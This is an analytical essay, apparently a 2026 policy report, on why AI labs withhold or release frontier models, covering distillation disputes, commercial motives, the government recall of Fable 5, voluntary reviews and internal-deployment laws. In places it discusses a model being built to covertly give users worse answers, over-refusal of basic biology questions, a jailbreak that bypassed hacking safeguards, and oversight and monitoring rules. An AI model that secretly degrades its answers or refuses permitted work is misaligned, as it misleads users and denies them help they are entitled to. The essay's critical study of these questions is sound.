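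A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. China's Ministry of Commerce had already given a fuller answer on July 27 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said that the accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. At a meeting in Chengdu the same month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to an American official. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saw irony in the American complaints, since Anthropic had trained its own models on huge amounts of internet data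 without asking permission.

The argument from timing has some force. Thirty-seven days is very little time to question a new model, train another on its answers and release the result, and Fable 5 was off the market for part of that period. But a developer can distil one model after another as they appear, and the advisory dates Moonshot's campaign to a year before Kimi K3. Both sides accept that distillation has legitimate uses, and Chinese labs very likely did a great deal of it.

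It is much less clear how much distillation helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The number of queries can't settle this, because it measures the developers' effort rather than how much their models improved. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the gains might not last as labs get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

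A lab can guard against distillation without keeping a model internal. Distillers need answers in bulk, so the lab can check identities, limit heavy use and hide the model's reasoning. The American agencies also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that honest customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. *Release tension* correctly calls denying access the surest protection, but a lab that denies it to everyone loses all sales of the model to stop a few buyers. Distillation is therefore a stronger reason to vet customers than to keep the model internal.

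### Selling the model or selling products

A lab can also earn money from a model by building software with it. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, from July 2026, argues that the best strategy depends on the size of the lab's lead. When one or two labs are far ahead, they should sell their models at a high markup. When several labs are nearly tied, competition drives down the price of models, so they should sell the best products they can build on their models. A lab with a narrow lead, as the article said OpenAI and Anthropic had, may do best to keep its strongest model and use it to build products that competitors with older models cannot match.

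One commercial reason to keep a model is that selling it also equips everyone who competes with the lab's products. If the lab keeps its best model, rival software companies have to work with weaker tools, and many of them are already held back by old products and slow organisations. Big Technology expected five to seven labs at the frontier rather than one or two, counting Chinese open-weight developers, Google, Meta and SpaceX. A lab that expects the price of models to collapse gives up less revenue by not selling one.

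Stratechery similarly argues that a company that owns the software people work in can keep them as customers, while the supplier of the underlying model is easy to replace. Cursor, a coding tool, lets its business customers switch between models without retraining their staff. As *Release tension* points out, Cursor can't offer a model it has no access to, so some customers may move to Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Owning the product also gives the lab a record of real work, which it can use to train better models if its terms allow.

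The strategy's weak point is that a lab with a lead of a few months has little time to design, sell and support a product, perhaps in an industry it knows little about, before rivals have equally good models. The strategy pays only if customers stay after that. They might stay with an accounting system that holds ten years of their records, but a programmer can replace a coding assistant in an afternoon. Products don't fully protect a model from copying either. The September advisory accused MiniMax of attacking Claude Code to extract data.

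So far, labs have cut off particular competitors but kept selling to everyone else. In mid-2025, when OpenAI was in talks to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic ended Windsurf's access to Claude. One of Anthropic's senior scientists said it "would be odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. *ai value chain*, a post on a company's blog, notes that Anthropic was expanding Claude Code at the time. In *the great segmentation*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz writes that OpenAI later cut off Cursor, citing breaches of contract, after SpaceX bought it. Neither company gave safety as the reason. These decisions resemble a supplier's refusal to serve a competitor and fall far short of Big Technology's scenario.

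### Revenue, investors and rival sellers

Big Technology concedes that keeping the best models would probably destroy a lab's API revenue. The loss would come at a bad time, because Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially in June 2026 to list on the stock market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that labs "need to raise another \$20 billion every year", and that investors want to see revenue grow. Interviewees mentioned this kind of financial pressure in ten of the 25 interviews, and the shortage of chips in the same number.

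Spending on chips puts pressure on labs to sell access to their models. Ball argues that the AI building boom assumes customers all over the world, and that nobody is spending $100 billion on data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. A lab that had signed contracts for such capacity and then restricted access would need another way to pay for it. Heavy internal use might eventually be worth the money, but it doesn't bring in revenue to cover this year's bills.

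A stock-market listing can also push a lab to keep its model to itself. Shareholders want profit, and many would presumably approve if the lab could show that its products earned more when nobody else had the model. But they are unlikely to accept for long an expensive model that earns nothing.

Rivals add to the pressure to sell, because a customer who can't buy one lab's best model will buy another's. A lab loses few customers by holding back if its public models are still the best on sale, or if its competitors hold back too. Anthropic had some protection from such losses in April, when OpenAI restricted its own new hacking model to vetted users a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It had less in September, after OpenAI began selling Astra to ordinary subscribers. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 without giving approved users a head start. Competition may have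 hurried that decision, or Anthropic's safeguards may have been ready.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that he wants to put the best models "in everyone's hands", and he called concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing". A month later he again warned against control by a handful of companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Such statements are easy to make for a company that earns its money by selling access, so the release of Astra is better evidence of OpenAI's policy.

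### Whether safety reasons cover commercial ones

Restricting Mythos Preview suited Anthropic's business. The company was short of chips and had just complained about distillation, and the restriction made its product more desirable. *Release tension* describes an Asian bank whose board called in its chief executive within days to ask how the bank could get access. Anthropic said it restricted the model because of its hacking ability, which is compatible with the commercial explanation.

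Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, sympathises with people who dismiss such warnings as marketing but thinks Anthropic believes them. He argues that the company's staff are convinced that they alone take the dangers seriously enough, and so they sincerely arrive at policies that also happen to be good for business. If he is right, asking whether Anthropic is sincere is less useful than asking whether a lab would keep a restriction that had no commercial benefit, or drop one that no longer served a safety purpose.

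Fable 5's limits on AI research are the hardest case to judge. At launch, Anthropic announced that the model would give people building frontier language models less effective help without telling them. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. In the model's system card, Anthropic gave a safety reason, the risk of speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, and noted that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. After protests, Anthropic dropped the secrecy and had Fable openly pass such requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* compares the restriction to Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools.

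Both motives would produce this rule, so we can learn little from its existence about which was stronger. Its exceptions would be better evidence. A safety rule should allow trustworthy researchers who compete with Anthropic and block careless developers who don't, while a commercial rule would do the reverse. If Anthropic were worried about the overall pace of AI development, we would also expect it to limit its own use of these models, yet in August 2026 it was using its strongest ones heavily for coding and generating data.

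According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release a model it calls Model 2, and described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains as part of routine research. Anthropic did not say that Model 2 was too dangerous to sell, so an unreleased model is not by itself evidence of danger or hoarding. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, and a lab may not want to prepare every modest improvement for sale.

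When a lab gives a safety reason for withholding a model, looking at how the lab uses the model internally helps test that reason. If the lab fears that criminals will misuse the model, it makes sense to deny it to the public while trusted staff go on using it. But a model that might act against its users' wishes exposes staff to that danger too, so a lab that cited this risk and changed nothing about its own use would deserve suspicion.

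Restraint is better evidence of sincerity when it costs a lab money. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August 2026 because of concerns about hacking. In the illustration above, a one-month delay to a model with a six-month lead raises the monthly profit needed from $833 million to $1 billion. It is hard to see what OpenAI gained commercially from the pause, apart from publicity. But the pause covered only part of the work, OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release the model, and customers had it by early September.

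If labs announced their release conditions in advance, the timing of a release could also show why they had held the model back. A model held back for safety should go on sale once its safeguards pass a stated test, while one held back for lack of chips should go on sale when new capacity arrives. By the time Anthropic released Fable 5, it had better guardrails and charged 60% less than for Mythos Preview, so either explanation fits. *Too dangerous to release*, an article from May 2026, notes that researchers without access to Mythos could hardly tell whether all of Anthropic's fears were justified. Independent testers with full access could judge the danger, and records of how the lab divided its chips would show how limited its capacity was.

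The same suspicion applies to labs' views on regulation. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, say that tighter scrutiny of open-weight models could protect the largest companies from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that nobody can withdraw such a model or repair its safeguards after release. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google signed an open letter against restrictions on open weights in July 2026, and that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined. All three companies mainly sell closed models, so a shared commercial interest does not explain why Anthropic declined. The split does not rule out mixed motives either, since a company gives up little by signing a letter.

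Commercial pressure can also make a lab less careful. By September, Anthropic was trying to loosen some of the safeguards on Mythos and Fable after customers complained about how often the models refused requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This would trade safety for sales if the looser safeguards let through more of the dangerous requests, but not if they let through only harmless ones that had been blocked by mistake.

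## How governments affect release and internal use

A government can stop a lab from selling a model. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch, and soon afterward it persuaded OpenAI to slow a release. Governments mostly intervene when a lab is about to give outsiders access to a model. They have fewer rules for models that stay inside a lab, so critics argue that regulation gives labs a reason not to release.

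### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February because the company would not supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In June the Commerce Department complained that Anthropic's guardrails were too weak.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon then got it to provide information about carrying out a cyberattack. Their finding led the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. His letter reached the company at 5:21 pm Washington time on June 12. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it would switch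 the models off for all customers to ensure it complied.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. Export controls keep sensitive technology away from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to a hacking risk. Under the letter's wording, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not. LBC reported that Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, expected that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. Unusually for a rule about AI, the order also restricted internal use, though only by foreign employees.

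Anthropic replied that the evidence was thin. Officials had given it only a verbal description of one narrow jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards that works only in particular circumstances. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Before the launch, internal and outside testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities.

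Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually despite its safeguards, so it tried to make attacks difficult and kept customers' data for 30 days to help detect them. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier lab could release new models. It still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

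The comparison with GPT-5.5 is the best part of this reply. If it is correct, the order did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model. But the comparison covers only the easy flaws in the demonstration, and the same trick might have got much more out of Fable 5 on harder code. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders have had to rely heavily on the account of the company that received it.

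The government lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations, and Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress". The government removed the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards against the problem that Amazon found. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. Some users then complained that it blocked basic biology questions and passed more coding work to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to get better at distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests.

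### GPT-5.6 and the split among the industry's supporters

While Fable 5 was off the market, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, a family of three models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. The government got a preview, and the wider release followed in July. Axios described a request, whereas *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated". The difference was probably small so soon after the government's order to Anthropic. RUSI, a British defence think tank, observes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the government had just shown it could command what labs offer voluntarily.

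These interventions divided people who normally support the industry. David Sacks, Trump's former AI and crypto czar, recalled that the president had promised a year earlier to win the AI race by being pro-innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argued that labs progress quickly partly because they keep overtaking one another, and that staged releases would slow this process. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the change "hugely bearish", since investors may pay less for a lab if the government can delay its best products.

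Others mainly wanted the government to be predictable. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Dan Shipper, chief executive of the AI subscription service Every, called a government role "super important", as long as officials balance safety against broad access. Clear rules might be gamed, however. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, warned that labs might do this with any benchmark that decided whether they could release a model.

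Sacks's warning depends on how close the Chinese labs are and how long American models have to wait. A 19-day wait is unlikely to decide the race, whichever of two assessments of the gap is right. Axios cited two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. RUSI was more cautious, finding that open models were catching up on benchmarks but closed models kept an advantage in the hardest kinds of exploitation.

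The damage to foreign customers' trust may last longer. They learned in June that they could lose access to an American model overnight. RUSI expects such episodes to push other countries towards building their own models or adopting open ones, many of them Chinese. That would confirm Sacks's fear, though in a different way. The risk also supports Pincus's remedy, because foreign customers could plan around a published review procedure much more easily than around a letter on a Friday evening.

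### What governs release in December 2026

No federal law yet requires a lab to get permission before it releases a model. Trump set up a voluntary review by executive order on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had to produce a classified test of hacking ability within 60 days, along with a programme for reviewing models before release, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The NSA's director has the final say on which models count as "covered", according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Developers of covered models can give the government a preview before anyone else outside the lab. The order does not let officials approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

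The White House finished the framework by early August and declined to publish it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who told Axios that even where details are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting that month agreed to the arrangement, but that much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access. A small lab could therefore build a covered model without knowing it. Separately, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine models before release, including versions with weaker safeguards, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open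 AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*.

On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI. A task force to oversee AI policy formally started work on October 15 and had until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. At its October 15 meeting, it told labs to report incidents promptly but discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

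In December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The deadlines don't depend on release, so a lab can't postpone them by keeping a model for internal use. But the pledges are voluntary, and the companies set no date by which the auditors must finish.

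Congress has moved towards stricter bills. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September also overrode state laws, but it imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By early December there were three more serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

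| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards, with tests before internal as well as external deployment |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A lab needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |

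Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Officials have no general licensing power, but after June a lab would be rash to ignore a request to wait. SAFE would go further than the others by letting CAISI limit how fast a lab's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. It would also make developers liable when unintended model behaviour harms third parties. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months.

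### Rules for models that stay inside

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Kwon and Casper (2026), examines how California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act and a proposed federal law treat internal use. The table gives the rules as they stood in January 2026. The EU row includes the code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the act. The proposed federal law is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a Senate bill from September 2025.

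| Rules | Before or at release | For internal use |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A public transparency report | A published plan that covers internal risks; a review before "extensive" internal use; confidential risk summaries every quarter; reports of serious incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | A public transparency report | Much the same as SB 53, but with 72 hours to report incidents, and developers must register with the state |
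| EU AI Act and code | A detailed report on the model's abilities and risks | A general safety plan; risk assessment throughout the model's life; reports of serious incidents |
| AIREA (proposed) | Participation in a federal testing programme, without which release is illegal | Code, training data and weights on request |

The law now addresses internal models. Both state laws require large developers to consider, for example, whether a model might get around the company's own oversight. Kwon and Casper argue that three gaps weaken such rules.

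One gap is that the laws' scope is unclear. SB 53 and RAISE apply some duties once a lab uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the term. It could refer to hours of use, number of staff or how far the lab relies on the results. The EU act is probably broader, since it covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that using a model to speed up commercial AI development should not qualify. They also read the act as treating a general-purpose model as "placed on the market" once its developer builds it into a working system, even an internal one. If so, labs might have to produce the EU's detailed report for internal models too, though Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly the general safety plan. These boundaries were untested when they wrote.

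Another gap arises because labs assess a model at fixed points while it keeps changing. Public models change in visible steps because customers want stable versions, but staff can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools and give it control over other models. If a lab assesses a model in January and makes small changes throughout February, the model may be able to do much more by March. The lab may still owe no new disclosure until the next quarterly summary, because it decides which changes are big enough to report. The EU code ties new assessments to changes in capability, but it also leaves much of the judgement about which changes matter to the developer.

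Regulators are still limited in what they can find out about internal models. Customers, researchers and competitors all examine a released model, and any of them can raise concerns, as Amazon did with Fable 5. Nobody outside the company can do this for an internal model. Under AIREA, officials could demand a company's code and weights, but they would first need to know that the company had a model worth examining. New York's register would tell them which companies to ask, but not which models those companies run. The quarterly summaries don't include the underlying test data, and neither state has an independent way to check them. California protects employees who handle serious risks if they report concerns, but RAISE has no equivalent protection.

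Kwon and Casper set out several ways to close these gaps. Duties could depend on what a model does, such as whether it does work the company relies on, or on the total computing power used to run it. Computing power is easier to verify, but it may be a poor measure of risk. Labs could also keep records of each change to a model for inspectors, and give regulators their test results and methods in confidence. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and drug companies send the US regulator their trial plans before testing begins.

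Confidential disclosure would be the most useful of these changes, because the others depend on regulators having facts they can check. It is also hard to arrange. The most informative evidence may help competitors, which is why Anthropic cut so much from METR's published assessment. A regulator could see such evidence without publishing it, but would need secure facilities and staff who understand the tests. Kwon and Casper also mention penalties, including a ban on outside releases until a lab's internal use complies with the rules. That ban would hurt only labs that want to sell their next model.

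### Whether release rules encourage labs to hold models back

Kwon and Casper conclude that if oversight concentrates on release, the most capable systems may stay inside labs, where oversight is weakest. Their reasoning is sound, since a duty that applies only on release adds to the cost of releasing and can lead a lab to withhold a model that was only just worth selling. However, their paper analyses legal texts and does not show that any lab has withheld a model for this reason.

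Reporting requirements are very unlikely to affect whether a lab releases a major model. A transparency report costs little compared with billions of dollars in sales, and labs already publish long reports on their models. SB 53 and RAISE also define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so supplying it to even a few approved partners appears to trigger the reporting duty. A lab could avoid that duty only by keeping the model internal.

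A government review that delays release uses up a larger share of a lab's lead when that lead is short. If a 30-day review begins when the model is finished, a lab with a six-month lead would lose a sixth of it but would still want the other five months. A minor update with a six-week lead would lose about 70% of it. Reviews therefore give labs some reason to skip small releases and save improvements for a larger one, unless officials can test the model while the lab does its own testing.

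Even if every lab wants to release its model, a government review can widen the gap in access between lab staff and the public, because staff may keep using the model while the public waits. By METR's estimate of Anthropic's current pace, a 30-day wait now puts the public as far behind as a two-month wait used to. This is one reason some critics object to delaying release without also limiting internal use.

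The risk of an unpredictable recall probably deters release more than a routine review does. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government for weeks and still had to withdraw it three days after launch, because a customer, Amazon, found a problem. Amazon could not have found it if Anthropic had kept the model internal. But keeping a model from the public would not have fully protected Anthropic, because the order also covered Mythos 5, which only approved users had, and applied to Anthropic's foreign staff.

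The labs' behaviour since June counts against the strong form of the charge. Anthropic negotiated for weeks to get Fable 5 back on sale, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also gave mainly commercial reasons why labs might keep their best models internal. Regulation may have added to delays in 2026, but there is little sign that it made either company give up on releasing models.

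Future laws could change this. Under AIREA, noncompliance would bar a company from releasing a model but not from using it internally. MONITOR would require approval before release, which would also make selling a model harder relative to keeping it for internal use. SAFE would remove most of this difference by testing models before either release or internal use. But it would need a workable definition of when internal deployment begins, because a model can go from experiment to everyday tool without anyone deciding to deploy it.

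## The case for wide access

Supporters of wide access distrust gatekeepers in both labs and governments. They fear that a few people will control the most useful technology in the economy while everyone else needs permission to use it. They propose different remedies. OpenAI wants to bring general AI to as many people as possible through its own products. Advocates of open weights want people to have models that nobody can take away from them. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, wants a publicly supported research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier.

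### Products, open weights and a research commons

In OpenAI's principles of April 2026, Altman contrasts a future in which a few companies control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, with one in which people hold that power in a decentralised way. He much prefers the second. The principles promise users broad freedom and defend OpenAI's enormous spending on data centres as a way to make AI cheap enough for everyone. They also call for democratic processes so that labs don't make the key decisions about AI alone.

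OpenAI's case for wide access allows exceptions. According to its principles, the company will err on the side of caution when it is uncertain, and may at times have to trade some "empowerment" of users for more "resilience" against AI's dangers. In the policy agenda it published in June, OpenAI (2026) presents free access to ChatGPT as a way to let everyone share in the new economy, but also supports federal testing of the most capable models and "trusted access" to AI tools for cyber defence.

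Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24, sets out the industry's case for open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release of Kimi K3 prompted the letter, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 3, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. They argue that a startup or university can build on an open model without training its own or paying frontier prices for every task. They also argue that a customer running its own copy can adapt it, keep control of its data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

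The signatories want the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They do not promise to publish any weights themselves. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which can sell chips to the makers of both open and closed models. He wrote that the world needs both kinds at the frontier, Fortune (2026) reported.

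In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski objects that scientists can reach the frontier only by joining one of a few secretive companies, while the universities behind many of the original breakthroughs can hardly study the resulting systems. He rejects "openness at all costs" but proposes a commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, that would give researchers from many institutions frontier-scale computing and access to the best models.

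Konwinski compares this choice to the early internet, when telephone and computer companies had every incentive to build a closed network. Vint Cerf's protocols and Tim Berners-Lee's web let anyone build without permission, and new industries followed. The analogy is weaker on cost, because anyone can copy a protocol for free, while Konwinski puts the cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Open protocols also didn't stop a few companies from dominating search and social media. Konwinski admits that a commons couldn't match the largest labs' budgets, but he hopes that having less money will push its researchers towards new designs and safety methods that the labs overlook.

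| Proposal | What an outsider gets | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's products | Use of a strong model on OpenAI's terms | OpenAI or a government |
| Open weights | A copy to run, study and change | Nobody |
| Research commons | Computing power and models for research | The commons' managers and funders |

### The argument they share

The three proposals rest on roughly the same argument:

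1. Whoever controls the best AI will have great power over everyone else, and good intentions are an unreliable restraint.
2. If many people have strong AI, they can compete with the most powerful group and resist it.
3. Many independent users and researchers will find errors that a lab's own staff miss.
4. Important inventions often come from people whom no lab or official would have chosen.
5. Society can keep the harm from wider access smaller than these benefits.

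Therefore, labs should make strong models widely available unless someone can give a specific and serious reason not to.

Open weights do the most to check power, because no company or government can withdraw them. OpenAI can close a customer's account, and people dispute whether API users gain any lasting power. But OpenAI's products probably do more for inventors nobody would have picked in advance, since someone with an idea and no hardware can try it in minutes. The computing commons would suit researchers who need to inspect and retrain a model to find its faults. It would do less for those unexpected inventors, because a committee would have to decide which projects get its chips.

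Konwinski argues that safety comes from correcting errors in the open, as in medicine and aviation. There is good evidence for this claim. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards without needing the weights. But aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes, so the method works only if society can survive the first mistakes.

Users can also misuse a model in ways its developer didn't expect, as OpenAI learned from GPT-3's customers. That is a reason to release models early and learn from how people use them, but also to keep the ability to monitor use and intervene, which a lab gives up when it releases a model's weights.

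### Fable 5's limits on AI research

Fable 5's limits on AI research tested these arguments in June 2026. The limits covered work such as building the software for a model's main training run, spreading training across many chips, and designing AI chips, according to page 13 of Anthropic's system card for the model.

Willison (2026) preserved the original wording, under which the limits would "not be visible to the user". When Fable's filters for hacking or biology blocked a request, users were told that the weaker Opus 4.8 would answer instead. For requests about AI development, Fable would still answer, but less well. Anthropic said it might alter the user's prompt before the model processed it, adjust the model's internal activity to push answers in a chosen direction (a "steering vector"), or retrain a small part of the model.

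Anthropic expected the limits to affect 0.03% of traffic, most of it from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so the burden would fall heavily on a few customers. If those organisations used Claude as much as the average customer, the limits would apply to roughly 30% of their requests or more. They are probably much heavier users, so the true share may be far lower. Still, an average over all customers is a poor measure of how the rule affected people who build models for a living.

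Many critics objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. They expected a tool to either do what they asked or tell them it wouldn't, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Suppose a researcher asks Fable to debug a training run and gets bad advice. Without a notice, the researcher can't tell whether the idea was wrong, the model made a mistake, or Anthropic had weakened the answer, and might drop a good idea. If Fable had openly refused, the researcher would have lost only the time it took to find another tool.

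In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called a model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted the open filters on hacking and biology as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's views. But he asked why AI research, supposedly another serious danger, didn't get the same kind of filter, and suspected that the company was protecting its lead. Anthropic itself calls the limits "competitive use safeguards" in a heading of its system card. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, warned that "secret sabotage" would strengthen the argument that labs use safety to justify monopoly.

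On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic reversed its decision to keep the safeguard hidden, and it revised the system card on June 11. In the explanation Willison quotes, Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It had chosen a hidden one, which can be narrower, to release Fable quickly with few false alarms. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

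Anthropic kept the limits, but its apps now openly sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, while its API blocked them by default and gave a reason. The revised card no longer estimates the share of traffic affected, and a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives. Some people would therefore lose help they would have received under the hidden version, but they would know they had lost it.

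Anthropic now gave a second reason for the limits, besides its concern about helping developers with weaker safeguards. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*) that America and its allies have an edge in advanced chips and in the software that runs them efficiently. The spokesperson said the limits were meant to stop adversaries from using Claude to erode that edge, for example by improving their own chips.

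This argument is strongest for chip design, and it doesn't justify applying the same filter to an American university as to a Chinese chipmaker. Anthropic could reply that customers lie about who they are, as the fake accounts in the distillation campaigns suggest. But it had already exempted approved organisations from some hacking safeguards, and could in principle do the same for AI researchers.

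Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, defends the restriction in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thinks Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models, even for purely competitive reasons, and that only the secrecy was a serious mistake. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. Konwinski goes further and thinks Anthropic was wrong to assume that the decision was its to make, so a better-designed filter would not satisfy him.

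The case supports the claim that outsiders catch a lab's mistakes, because Anthropic's own staff had approved the policy and the company changed it within about a day. It also shows that restrictions can hinder outside checks. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some also withheld their private tests because Anthropic would keep the prompts for 30 days. But the critics learned of the hidden limits by reading the system card, so the correction depended mostly on disclosure, and a lab can disclose its rules without widening access to its models.

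### Howard's proposal that the leading lab restrict itself

Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast.ai, thought Anthropic had the restriction backwards. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, he proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else gets access to it. He argued that the frontier would then "by definition" stop advancing and other labs could catch up, which would reduce the imbalance of power. Howard himself would rather spread self-improving AI as widely as possible than slow it down, but he thinks a lab that wants a slowdown should first restrict its own staff's use of the model.

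The frontier could still advance under this rule, however. Suppose lab A's best model scores 100 on some index and lab B's scores 90. A keeps its promise not to use its top model for research, but B uses A's model to build one that scores 105. B now has the top model and must stop using it for research, but A may use it, and builds a model that scores 110. Both labs have followed the rule, and the frontier has moved ten points. The rule holds back progress only until a follower catches up, and it helps followers catch up.

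Lab A would also keep improving its models in the meantime, since its researchers could work with older ones. METR's estimate of how much AI contributed to Anthropic's doubled pace implies that, without any AI, the company would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before the doubling. A public ranking also leaves a loophole because it doesn't include unreleased models. A lab could keep its strongest model secret and go on using it, unless inspectors could look inside the lab.

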